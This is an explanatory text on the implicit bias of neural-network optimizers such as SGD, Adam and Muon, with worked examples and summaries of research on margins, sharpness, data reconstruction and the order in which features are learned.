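# Whether learning algorithms leave hidden properties in trained networks that explain where they succeed or fail

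## How a learning algorithm chooses among networks that fit the same data

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as an image or a passage of text into an output such as a label or a guess at the next word. Training sets the weights using a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples. Most training also uses the gradient of the loss, which lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. An optimizer, such as stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or Adam, repeatedly uses gradients to make small changes to the weights until the loss stops falling. A learning algorithm includes the optimizer, the objective and the source of the training examples.

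Language models usually go through at least two stages of training. During pretraining, a network learns to predict missing or following words across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and continues training on a smaller, more specific task. After either stage, developers mostly compare networks by their loss or accuracy on the task. Networks with equal scores can still differ internally, and the difference may show only when someone trains them further, compresses them or gives them unfamiliar inputs. Researchers disagree on how much of this difference comes from the learning algorithm and how much from architecture, data and tuning.

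### Many weight settings with the same loss

Fitting a straight line to a set of points means choosing two numbers, a slope and an intercept. The squared error is a convex function of those two numbers, shaped like a bowl with a single minimum. Every optimizer that works therefore ends at the same line, and the choice of optimizer affects only speed.

A large network usually has far more weights than it needs. Each training example puts one condition on the weights, which is that the network's output for that input must equal the label. With $n$ weights and $d$ examples, that leaves about $n-d$ directions in which the weights can move without breaking any condition. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) makes this count exact for networks with smooth activation functions. When $n$ exceeds $d$, the weight settings with zero loss, if any exist, form a smooth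 surface of dimension $n-d$, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the labels. The paper also proves that such settings exist for a class of feedforward networks whose last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples. A network of this kind with a million weights and ten thousand examples has a 990,000-dimensional surface of perfect fits.

The count does not carry over to language-model pretraining, where there is too much text to fit exactly, but different networks can still reach the same loss. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, note that a large model can imitate a smaller one by setting its extra weights to zero. Yet in their experiments, large models did better on later tasks than small models with almost the same pretraining loss. Training had therefore led the large models to different solutions, even though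 imitating the small ones would have given almost the same loss.

Swapping two hidden units together with all their connections changes a network's weights but not the function it computes, so the distance between two networks' weights is, by itself, weak evidence that they behave differently. Im, Tao and Branson (2016), in *An empirical analysis of the optimization of deep network loss surfaces*, therefore compared outputs. From the same starting weights, different optimizers produced image classifiers that each misclassified about 11% of held-out images and disagreed with one another on about 8%. If the networks had differed only in the order of their hidden units, they would not have disagreed at all. Because reruns of one optimizer ended in regions where the loss surface looked similar, the researchers suspected that each optimizer makes characteristic choices at saddle points, where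 the loss is level but falls in some directions and rises in others.

### How optimizers turn gradients into steps

SGD computes the gradient $g_t$ on a small batch of examples and moves the weights $w_t$ against it, by an amount that the learning rate $\eta$ sets:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t.$$

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed a rule that keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the root of the second. Leaving out small corrections, and treating every weight separately:

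$$m_t = g_t + \beta_1\,(m_{t-1} - g_t),\qquad v_t = g_t^2 + \beta_2\,(v_{t-1} - g_t^2),\qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}.$$

The numbers $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how long the averages remember. With both at zero the fraction becomes $g_t/|g_t|$, which is the sign of the gradient, and Adam becomes sign descent:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t).$$

A weight with a slope of 10 and a weight with a slope of 0.001 then move equally far. The widely used variant AdamW also shrinks the weights slightly at each step (weight decay).

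Muon, a newer optimizer, works on a whole matrix of weights at once. Any gradient matrix $G$ has a singular value decomposition $G = USV^\top$. The columns of $U$ and $V$ pair up output and input directions, and the diagonal matrix $S$ holds the strength of each pair, its singular value. Muon keeps the directions and replaces every non-zero strength with one:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, UV^\top.$$

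In practice, Muon averages gradients over time before this operation and approximates $UV^\top$ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, called the Newton–Schulz iteration. Directions with very small singular values do not reach full strength, an effect that *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) examines. The documentation for the version of Muon in PyTorch, a standard software library, restricts the method to the weight matrices of hidden layers and recommends an optimizer such as AdamW for everything else, so a network described as "trained with Muon" has usually been trained with two optimizers.

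All these rules fit one template, the preconditioned step

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, P_t\, g_t,$$

in which a matrix $P_t$, the preconditioner, multiplies the gradient (or its running average) first. For SGD, $P_t$ is the identity and changes nothing. For Adam it is diagonal, with entries $1/\sqrt{v_t}$, so it rescales each weight on its own. A non-diagonal preconditioner also lets the slope of one weight alter the step of another. Muon's step has this form, since $UV^\top = (GG^\top)^{-1/2}G$ when $G$ has full row rank. Shampoo, an older relative, builds its preconditioners from the accumulated history of gradients.

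Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, give a second way to see the family. Each rule, without its averaging, picks the change $\Delta w$ that minimizes

$$g^\top \Delta w + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \Delta w\rVert^2,$$

a trade between lowering the loss and keeping the step short, where $\lambda$ sets the price of length. The rules differ only in the norm, the way of measuring length. A small case makes the difference visible. Take the gradient matrix $G = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$, which contains a strong pattern along $(1,1)$ with singular value 3 and a weak pattern along $(1,-1)$ with singular value 1.

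| Rule | Length of a step | Direction of the step for $G$, up to sign | Strengths of the two patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean length of all entries | $\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$ | 3 and 1 |
| Sign descent | largest entry | $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 2 and 0 |
| Muon, ideal form | largest singular value | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 1 and 1 |

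Gradient descent keeps the three-to-one ratio, Muon evens it out, and sign descent here drops the weak pattern. The sign descent result depends on the choice of coordinates. If we rotate the axes so that the two patterns lie along them, $G$ becomes a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1, and sign descent takes the same step as Muon. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) studied this dependence in models that write a matrix as a product of two factors, where rotating both factors leaves the loss unchanged. Gradient descent's solution rotates with the factors, but Adam's does not. On four hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths per pixel, the distance between Adam's and gradient descent's solutions was hundreds to thousands of times the distance between the solutions of two gradient descent runs with different step sizes.

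### A worked example with two weights

The smallest case in which the rule decides the answer has two weights and one training example. A linear model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and it must map the input $(2,1)$ to 5. The loss is

$$L(w) = \tfrac12\,(2w_1 + w_2 - 5)^2,$$

and every point on the line $2w_1 + w_2 = 5$ brings it to zero. The gradient is the error $2w_1 + w_2 - 5$ times the input $(2,1)$.

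If both weights start at zero, the error is $-5$ and the gradient is $(-10,-5)$. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent moves the weights to $(1, 0.5)$, then to $(1.5, 0.75)$, and continues along the line through zero in the direction $(2,1)$. The weights stay on this line because every gradient is a multiple of the single input, $(2,1)$. The only perfect fit on the line is $(2,1)$, because $2\cdot2 + 1\cdot1 = 5$.

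Sign descent uses only the fact that both slopes are negative. It raises both weights by equal amounts and so travels along $(1,1)$. It meets the line where $2c + c = 5$, at $(5/3, 5/3)$. (The steps have to shrink near the end, since steps of a fixed size would generally hop back and forth across the line.)

Both models fit the training example perfectly. On the new input $(1,-1)$, gradient descent's model predicts $2 - 1 = 1$, and sign descent's predicts $5/3 - 5/3 = 0$. Any other prediction is also possible with some point on the line, and the training data gives no reason to prefer one point over another. Each optimizer reached the point that is smallest by its own measure of length. Of all the points on the line, $(2,1)$ has the smallest Euclidean length, about 2.24, while $(5/3, 5/3)$ has the smallest maximum entry.

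The full Adam rule would give the same result in this example. In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) write the inputs as rows of a matrix $X$ and the targets as a vector $y$. They prove that if $X\,\mathrm{sign}(X^\top y)$ is a multiple of $y$, then Adam and two related optimizers, starting from zero, converge to a multiple of $\mathrm{sign}(X^\top y)$. Here $X^\top y = (10,5)$, its signs are $(1,1)$, and the condition holds because there is only one target. Muon would reach the same solution as gradient descent. A gradient with a single row has only one singular value, so evening out the singular values changes the length of the step but not its direction.

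*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) showed that optimizers do not always find the smallest fit in their own norm. For linear regression, gradient descent converges to the perfect fit nearest its starting point, whatever the step size or the batch. For steepest descent in other norms, the end point can depend on the step size, and even infinitely small steps can miss the smallest fit. The paper's result for classifiers, which concerns margins, is simpler.

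Real networks can also reach nearly the same error while making different predictions. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon to forecast how much the prices of S&P 500 stocks would fluctuate the next day. In eleven of twelve comparisons, two optimizers that started from the same weights and received the data in the same order produced forecasts 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than repeated runs of either one. The exception was Adam against Muon on a transformer. The forecasts differed by 5 to 17% of the typical error, while the sizes of the models' errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. Near-equal errors are more likely on this task because stock volatility is so noisy that a simple linear formula had the lowest error of all. The team also tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each optimizer,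 so the differences between forecasts cannot be attributed to the update rule alone.

### Hidden properties and the three links of the claim

A hidden property is a property of a trained network that cannot be determined from its score on the training task. In the two-weight example, the size of the largest weight is a hidden property, because it is 2 in one model and 5/3 in the other, while the loss is zero in both. A learning algorithm's implicit bias is its tendency to reach one kind of solution among the many that fit the data, without an explicit instruction to do so.

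To explain a network's later success or failure by a hidden property that its learning algorithm left in it, researchers need separate evidence for three claims. The algorithm must produce the property, the property must be measurable in the trained network, and it must cause the success or failure rather than just correlate with it.

There is fairly good evidence that the learning algorithm influences sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves upward around the trained weights. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026), for instance, reports that SGD ends in flatter regions than L-BFGS, an optimizer that estimates curvature from past gradients. Sharpness is harder to measure, because in many networks one can multiply the weights of one layer by ten and divide those of the next by ten without changing the function, yet ordinary sharpness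 changes. Adaptive sharpness corrects for this by measuring how the loss rises when each weight is changed in proportion to its size.

Studies disagree on whether flatter networks perform better. Liu and colleagues pretrained models on simplified, machine-generated text until their losses were nearly equal and close to the best possible. Among these models, flatness correlated strongly with better performance on later tasks. Liu and colleagues also proved that batch noise in SGD favors flat solutions, but their experiments used AdamW. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested adaptive sharpness on larger and more ordinary tasks in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. Across 56 vision transformers, its correlation with test error was near zero or negative. Sharpness correlated instead with training settings such as the learning rate, and in several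 cases sharper networks did better on data unlike the training set.

### Judging optimizers by where they end up

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers should judge optimizers by the kind of solution they reach as well as by their speed, and should design some of them to reach a particular kind. They say the field based its view of training on convex problems, and that when large networks turned out to train reliably despite early fears of bad minima, speed seemed the only thing left to improve. They contrast convex problems, where the optimizer affects only speed, with non-convex ones, where it also affects which solution training reaches. This contrast needs a small correction, because the optimizer can affect the solution whenever there is more than one minimum. The loss in the two-weight example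 is convex, but its minima form a line, and which of them training reaches depends on the optimizer.

They offer two illustrations as something close to thought experiments. The first is a preconditioner whose diagonal entries grow with the size of the weights, $P = \mathrm{diag}(|w|^{\beta})$ with $\beta > 0$. Weights near zero barely move, so training mostly changes weights that are already large, and the trained network has many near-zero weights that one can delete. Training also becomes slower and more delicate, so a ranking by speed would reject this optimizer, but someone who needs a small network might want it. The second illustration, a set of small experiments with Shampoo, concerns forgetting.

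They also answer two objections. The first is that writing the model's weights in a different form might do anything an optimizer can, so there is no need to put the bias in the optimizer. They do not dispute this, but reply that one approach may be much easier to use than the other. Also, someone fine-tuning a pretrained model can no longer change its architecture but can still change how it learns. The second objection is that people should let a system learn what it needs from data instead of building in biases by hand. They reply that every optimizer in use already has some bias, so it is better to understand it and choose it on purpose. This is a good reason to study implicit bias, but it bears mainly on whether algorithms produce hidden properties. Choosing an optimizer for the solution it reaches also requires knowing which properties help on which tasks.

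## Which solution each optimizer converges to

In the two-weight regression example, training ended at a perfect fit, and which one depended on the optimizer. Classification training usually has no such end point. A linear classifier computes the score $w^\top x$ for an input $x$ and predicts the label $+1$ if the score is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. It is often trained with the logistic loss, which is $\log(1+e^{-y\,w^\top x})$ for an example with label $y$. The data are linearly separable if some $w$ gives every training example the right label. Doubling such a $w$ doubles every score, which lowers the loss but changes no prediction. The loss therefore approaches zero without reaching it at any finite $w$, and the weights grow without bound as training continues.

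Predictions depend only on the direction of $w$, so the theorems in this area concern the direction. They compare directions by their margin,

$$\gamma(w)=\min_i \frac{y_i\,w^\top x_i}{\lVert w\rVert},$$

which is the score of the worst-placed training example relative to the length of the weights. With the Euclidean norm, written $\ell_2$, the margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the closest example. Other norms give other margins, and the direction with the largest margin can change with the norm.

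### Why the direction settles while the weights grow

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on separable data produces weights of the form

$$w(t)=\hat w\,\log t+\rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ points in the direction with the largest $\ell_2$ margin and the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The theorem holds for any starting point, any fixed step size that is small enough, and any smooth, decreasing loss whose slope dies off exponentially, as the logistic loss's does.

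The direction of the weights settles because the slope of the loss is exponential. For large scores, an example contributes to the gradient in proportion to $e^{-y\,w^\top x}$, so an example with a score of 10 counts about 22,000 times as much as one with a score of 20. As the weights grow, the gaps between scores grow too, until the gradient consists almost entirely of the examples closest to the boundary, the support vectors. Gradient descent keeps adding multiples of these examples to the weights, and the starting point and early steps become a negligible share of the total. The limiting direction is therefore a positive combination of its own closest examples, which is the condition that characterizes the largest $\ell_2$ margin.

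The same exponential makes the process slow. Each time the scores rise by one, the gradient shrinks by a factor of about 2.7, so the next rise takes about 2.7 times as many steps. The loss falls like $1/t$, but the error in the direction falls only like $1/\log t$, so halving that error requires squaring the number of steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes late training as growth in the norm combined with a slow rotation toward the maximum-margin direction.

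Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, although the training error had reached zero by epoch 2,000. Meanwhile, the loss on held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. Larger weights make a classifier more confident, including about the images it still gets wrong, so the loss can rise while the number of mistakes falls. The theorem does not cover networks whose layers all train at once, so this experiment only suggests that the mechanism extends to them.

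### How the optimizer's norm becomes the margin's norm

Gunasekar and colleagues proved a general version for steepest descent in any norm. On separable data with the exponential loss $e^{-y\,w^\top x}$, it converges to the largest margin in that norm from any starting point, if the steps are small enough.

The reason is easiest to see with very small steps. Suppose some direction $u$, of length one in the chosen norm, separates the data with the largest possible margin $\gamma^*$. The negative gradient is the sum of the examples $y_i x_i$, each multiplied by its own loss, so moving along $u$ lowers the total loss $L$ at a rate of at least $\gamma^* L$ per unit of length. Steepest descent picks the direction with the fastest fall per unit of length, so it does at least as well. After a path of length $s$,

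$$L \le L_0\,e^{-\gamma^* s}.$$

The total loss is at least the loss of the lowest-scoring example, so that example's score is at least $\gamma^* s-\log L_0$. The length of the weights is at most $s$ plus their length at the start. The margin is the lowest score divided by the length of the weights, so it approaches $\gamma^*$ as $s$ grows. The result uses the optimizer's own norm because its steps are measured in that norm, and the length of the steps limits the length of the weights.

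Adam is not exactly steepest descent, because it averages the gradient and the squared gradient over different periods. Zhang, Zou and Cao nevertheless proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) that it reaches the largest margin in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which measures a weight vector by its largest absolute entry. They assume that Adam uses the whole dataset at every step, that $\beta_1\le\beta_2$, that no entry of the first gradient is zero, and that the learning rate falls to zero slowly enough for its sum to be infinite.

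They also leave out the stability constant, about $10^{-8}$, that practical versions of Adam add to the denominator. On separable data the gradients shrink toward zero, so this constant eventually dominates the denominator. Adam then behaves like gradient descent with momentum and moves toward the $\ell_2$ margin. In experiments reported in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025) saw Adam move first toward the $\ell_\infty$ margin and then toward the $\ell_2$ margin, but the second phase came only after unrealistically long training. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) analyzes this change within a single run.

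Batch size can also affect which solution an optimizer reaches. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) constructed datasets on which Adam converges to the $\ell_2$ solution when it uses one example per step. Signum, which takes the sign of an averaged gradient, converges to the $\ell_\infty$ solution at any batch size.

The results for Muon apply to weights that form a matrix, as in a linear classifier with several classes, which has one row of weights per class. The margin is then the smallest lead of the correct class's score over another class's, divided by the norm of the whole matrix. Fan and colleagues proved that spectral descent, which is Muon without averaging, maximizes this margin in the spectral norm (the largest singular value). Adam and sign descent maximize it in the max-norm (the largest absolute entry). With two classes and a single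 weight vector, the spectral norm equals the Euclidean norm, so Muon and gradient descent converge to the same solution.

### An example where the labels differ

Suppose the training set contains the point $(3,1)$ with a positive label and its mirror image $(-3,-1)$ with a negative label. The weights $w$ classify both points correctly exactly when $3w_1+w_2$ is positive, and the margin is $3w_1+w_2$ divided by the length of $w$.

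Among weights of Euclidean ($\ell_2$) length one, the margin $3w_1+w_2$ is largest along $(3,1)$, where it is $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$. If instead neither weight may exceed one in absolute value (an $\ell_\infty$ limit), the margin is largest at $(1,1)$, where it is 4. The $\ell_2$ margin of $(1,1)$ is only 2.83, and the $\ell_\infty$ margin of $(3,1)$ is only 3.33.

Gradient descent started from zero moves along $(3,1)$ from the first step, because every gradient is a multiple of that vector. Adam without its stability constant moves along $(1,1)$, because it divides each coordinate of the gradient by that coordinate's size, which removes the factor of three. Both classify the training set perfectly. For the new input $(1,-2)$, gradient descent's solution gives a score proportional to $3-2=1$ and predicts a positive label, while Adam's gives a score proportional to $1-2=-1$ and predicts a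 negative label.

An example that separates Muon from gradient descent needs matrix inputs. Let the positive example be $\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$, the gradient matrix from the earlier comparison of optimizers, and the negative example be minus that matrix. The score of an input is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the corresponding weight.

| Rule | Direction of the weights | Score for $\begin{pmatrix}2&-3\\-3&2\end{pmatrix}$ | Score for $\begin{pmatrix}1&-3\\-3&1\end{pmatrix}$ |
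|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$ | 2 | −2 |
| Adam | $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ | −2 | −4 |
| Muon, ideal form | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 4 | 2 |

Only Adam's solution rejects the first new input, and only Muon's accepts the second. Muon can also lose its spectral bias and move toward the Frobenius norm, which is the Euclidean length of all the matrix's entries taken as one vector. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) uses matrix inputs like these to study when this happens.

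The training data do not determine which of these labels is right. Standard bounds in learning theory imply that classifiers with large margins do well on new data from the same source, as Vardi (2022) explains in the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*. This helps explain why gradient descent often generalizes, but it does not show which norm suits a given task.

### Networks with several layers

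Weaker versions of the theorems hold for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all weights by $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha^L$. Networks of $L$ layers without bias terms have this property if their activation function is linear or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. For homogeneous networks, *Flavors of Margin* (2024) proved this weaker form of margin maximization for all steepest descent rules. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result to Adam and to rules with momentum, including Muon.

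In their result, Adam's limit concerns the $\ell_\infty$ margin over all weights, and Muon's concerns the largest singular value in any layer. The usual pairing of Muon for the matrices $W_k$ with Adam for the remaining parameters $u$ maximizes the margin in a hybrid norm,

$$\lVert\theta\rVert=\max\Big\{\frac{\eta_A}{\eta_M}\,\max_k\lVert W_k\rVert_{\text{spectral}},\ \lVert u\rVert_\infty\Big\},$$

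where $\eta_A$ and $\eta_M$ are the base learning rates of the two optimizers. Their ratio therefore affects where training ends as well as how fast it gets there. Doubling Muon's rate halves the weight that the norm puts on the matrices.

These theorems guarantee less than the linear ones. The limit satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin (it is a KKT point), but it need not be the global maximum. Gronich and Vardi also assume that the weights converge in direction to a limit with a positive margin, that the learning rate falls faster than $t^{1/L-1}$, and that the network is smooth, which excludes ordinary ReLU. Since the margin concerns the weights, maximizing it may not determine which function the network learns. Soudry and colleagues point out that a nonlinear network can have many equivalent maximum-margin solutions, so the one that training reaches must depend on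 further biases.

To test the theory, Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks on 2,048 MNIST images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, stopping when the loss reached $10^{-8}$. Gradient descent ended with the largest $\ell_2$ margin, Muon with the largest spectral margin, and Adam and Signum with the largest $\ell_\infty$ margins. The same ranking appeared in ReLU networks, even though they seemed to violate the condition needed to extend the proof to them.

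### Adam and the learning rate schedule

The assumption about the learning rate matters because Adam loses its $\ell_\infty$ bias in deep networks if the rate falls too slowly, as Gronich and Vardi showed in *Watch Your Step* (November 2026).

The cause is the running average of squared gradients, $v_t$, which can shrink by at most a factor of $\beta_2$ per step. If the learning rate falls quickly, the gradients shrink slowly and $v_t$ keeps up with them. Adam's step then approaches the sign of the gradient, so Adam maximizes the $\ell_\infty$ margin. At a higher learning rate, the gradients shrink about as fast as $v_t$ can, and large gradients from early in training still make up much of $v_t$. The relative sizes of its entries then stop changing, at values that depend on the history of the run, and Adam acts like gradient descent with momentum and a fixed diagonal preconditioner. It maximizes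 an $\ell_2$ margin whose norm penalizes weights more if they had large early gradients.

For a learning rate proportional to $t^{\alpha}$, the boundaries depend on the degree $L$, which is the number of layers for linear and ReLU networks without biases.

| Degree $L$ | $\ell_\infty$ margin | $\ell_\infty$ margin under an extra condition | Margin that depends on the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\alpha<0$ | 0 to 0.5 | $\alpha>0.5$ |
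| 2 | $\alpha<-0.5$ | −0.5 to 0 | $\alpha>0$ |
| 3 | $\alpha<-0.67$ | −0.67 to −0.17 | $\alpha>-0.17$ |
| 10 | $\alpha<-0.9$ | −0.9 to −0.4 | $\alpha>-0.4$ |

The extra condition in the middle column is that the gradient's direction converges and none of its entries vanishes relative to the rest. A constant learning rate ($\alpha=0$) belongs in the last column for every network with three or more layers. For deep linear networks in that column, the paper proves that no single norm describes the limits of all runs. In its simplest construction, changing only the starting weights changes the direction training converges to. Gunasekar and colleagues found a similar dependence in 2018 for AdaGrad, an older optimizer that divides by the root of the sum of all past squared gradients. That sum also stays finite on separable data, so the early steps keep influencing later ones.

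The experiments used three-layer ReLU networks and 1,024 digits. As predicted, the $\ell_\infty$ margin was largest with the fastest-falling learning rate and smallest with constant or nearly constant rates. The stability constant made little difference during most of training. Late in the runs with faster-falling rates, it lowered the $\ell_\infty$ margin and raised the $\ell_2$ margin, but did not change the ranking of the schedules.

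### Adam and the choice of coordinates

The $\ell_\infty$ norm depends on the choice of axes. If we rotate the axes in the two-class example so that $(3,1)$ lies along the first axis, its coordinates become $(\sqrt{10},0)$. Sign descent from zero then changes only the first weight, so its classifier points toward the positive example, as gradient descent's does. The two classifiers now agree on the point originally at $(1,-2)$, although the rotation left all distances between the points unchanged.

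Singh turned this observation into a test for the two-factor models described earlier. If an optimizer is steepest descent in a norm that doesn't change when the factors are rotated, its solution rotates with them. The spectral and Euclidean norms pass this test, but the $\ell_\infty$ norm doesn't. The test matters for transformers because their attention heads, which determine how much each word draws on the others, compare words using a product of two matrices, the query and key weights.

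To check the prediction, Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The two networks in each pair initially computed the same function, but one had its query and key weights rotated. After one step with Adam, their outputs differed by about 10,000 times as much as those of control pairs, which differed initially by a tiny random disturbance. By the end of training, the products of their query and key weights differed by 56%. Pairs trained with SGD stayed as close as the controls. Pairs trained with Muon drifted apart later, but so did their controls, which suggests that rounding errors caused the drift.

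Coordinate dependence is only part of what makes Adam different. When the task was to recover a hidden matrix from incomplete measurements, Adam's relative error was 0.57. A variant that removes the dependence on coordinates by dividing every gradient entry by one shared number had an error of 0.20. A third version also removes the dependence but uses different step sizes for different rows, and its error was 0.46. Singh attributes about 30% of the gap between 0.57 and 0.20 to coordinate dependence and the rest to unequal step sizes.

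### Recovering training data from the weights

A maximum-margin solution depends on the training examples closest to the boundary, so the final weights may reveal something about those examples. In *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (October 2026), Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum tested whether the optimizer affects how much of the training data an outsider can recover. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on 500 images at a time, using SGD, Adam or Muon. They then tried to reconstruct the images from the final weights, knowing the architecture and the optimizer but none of the data. Roughly, they searched for images that would satisfy the conditions linking a maximum-margin network to its training set.

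They scored the 30 best reconstructions for similarity to real training images, on a scale where they consider anything above 0.4 recognizable.

| Task | Muon | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, odd or even | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Photographs, vehicle or animal | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Photographs, ten classes | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

The margin conditions may explain Adam's low scores. At an $\ell_2$ solution, the weight vector is a combination of contributions from the examples on the margin, so the relative size of every weight carries information about them. At an $\ell_\infty$ solution, the condition involves only which weights have the largest absolute value and their signs, so many different sets of images can satisfy it. The spectral condition falls in between because it involves the leading singular directions of each layer. Consistent with this explanation, only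 images on or near the margin were recognizably reconstructed.

Muon leaked the most, although this reasoning predicts that SGD would. Habani and colleagues attribute this to speed. Muon reached a very low loss within 10,000 iterations, while SGD needed about a million, so the SGD networks may have been further from their limit. When the team trained all networks to a loss below $10^{-8}$, the gap narrowed in some settings. With 100 photographs the scores were 0.62 for SGD and 0.70 for Muon, but with 500 they were 0.23 and 0.61. In one deeper network the two were almost equal. The comparison also doesn't fully separate the two optimizers, because the Muon networks used SGD for their first and last layers.

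Adam had the lowest score in each of these settings, but the explanation is now in doubt. Both the explanation and the method used against the Adam networks assume that Adam reached an $\ell_\infty$ solution. *Watch Your Step* shows that Adam maximizes a weighted $\ell_2$ margin under some common schedules, and notes that a method built on that margin might recover more. Adam's low scores therefore measure resistance only to the methods that the team tried, and Habani and colleagues claim no formal guarantee of privacy.

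### Language models stopped early

The margin theorems describe the limit of long training on data that the model can classify perfectly. Language-model pretraining meets neither condition. The same opening words continue differently in different texts, so no weights can predict every next word with certainty. Gunasekar and colleagues note that the loss can then reach its minimum at finite weights. In that case the weights need not grow forever, and there may be no positive margin to maximize.

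Even on separable data, early stopping would leave a model far from the limit. While the scores are small, all examples contribute to the gradient, so the argument about support vectors does not yet apply. The guaranteed rates are also slow. In the best case Zhang and colleagues cover, the bound on the gap between Adam's margin and its limit shrinks about tenfold when the number of steps grows a thousandfold. Transformers also break the homogeneity assumption, because multiplying all their weights by a constant does not multiply the output by a fixed power of that constant. Gronich and Vardi list such models as an open problem.

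In the dispute about Adam's stability constant, early stopping favors the side that treats the constant as negligible, because a run that ends while the gradients are still well above the constant never enters the phase in which Adam behaves like gradient descent. For AdamW, the usual choice for language models, Xie and Li proved in 2024 that if the weights converge, they satisfy the first-order conditions for minimizing the loss under a cap on the absolute value of each weight. This result does not involve margins and is closer to pretraining than the margin theorems are, but it still describes an end point that a short run may not reach.

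The norm influences each step whether or not training reaches a limit. With ideal Muon, no singular value of a layer's total change can exceed the sum of the learning rates, whatever the data and whenever training stops. Singh's pairs of transformers also diverged under Adam at the first step. These facts suggest that two optimizers will leave different weights in a language model, but we can't predict from them which words the models will disagree on. The margin theorems apply most directly to a linear classifier trained on a language model's fixed internal features until long after it labels every example correctly.

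## The order in which features are learned and the reliance on shortcuts

The optimizer affects the order in which a network learns patterns in its data, as well as where training ends, and the effect on order is visible early in training. Simplicity bias is the tendency to learn the strongest or simplest patterns first and to add complexity in steps. This bias can help, but it can also harm when the strongest pattern is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but not in other settings. For example, if most waterbirds in the training photographs appear over water, a network can classify them by the background and then misclassify a duck in a field.

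### Two directions, learned in opposite orders

A two-layer network without activation functions computes $VUx$ for an input $x$. Suppose the inputs vary equally in all directions. The correlations between inputs and outputs then form a matrix whose singular value decomposition splits the task into separate directions, each with its own strength $s$. To fit the data, the network has to reach strength $s$ in each direction.

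Let $u$ and $v$ be the network's strengths in one direction in its first and second layers. This direction contributes $\tfrac12(s-uv)^2$ to the loss. If the layers start out equal and aligned with the data, gradient descent with very small steps changes the product $\sigma=uv$ at the rate

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt}=2\sigma(s-\sigma),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{s}{1+\left(\frac{s}{\sigma_0}-1\right)e^{-2st}}.$$

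The gradients for $u$ and $v$ are proportional to $v$ and $u$ respectively, so a direction that the network barely uses has almost no gradient. Its strength grows exponentially at the rate $2s$, so it stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. This takes time proportional to $1/s$, apart from a logarithmic factor in the starting size. Once the strong directions are in place and the weak ones are still near zero, the network is close to a saddle point, and the loss stays almost level until the next direction grows.

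Under spectral descent, the simplified form of Muon, both layers grow at the same constant speed in every direction that does not yet fit, however small its gradient. Starting from zero, this gives

$$\sigma(t)=\min(t^2,\,s),$$

and each direction is complete after a time $\sqrt{s}$. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, proved the equal-speed result. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, set it beside the older result for gradient descent and asked what is lost when all directions grow together.

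When one direction has strength 4 and the other has strength 1, the order of completion reverses. In the table, gradient descent starts from $\sigma_0=0.001$, and a direction counts as complete when it is within 1% of its target. The two rows use different time scales, so only the order within each row is meaningful.

| Rule | Time to complete $s=4$ | Time to complete $s=1$ | Strengths when the first direction is complete |
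|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.6 | 5.8 | 3.96 and 0.02 |
| Spectral descent | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 |

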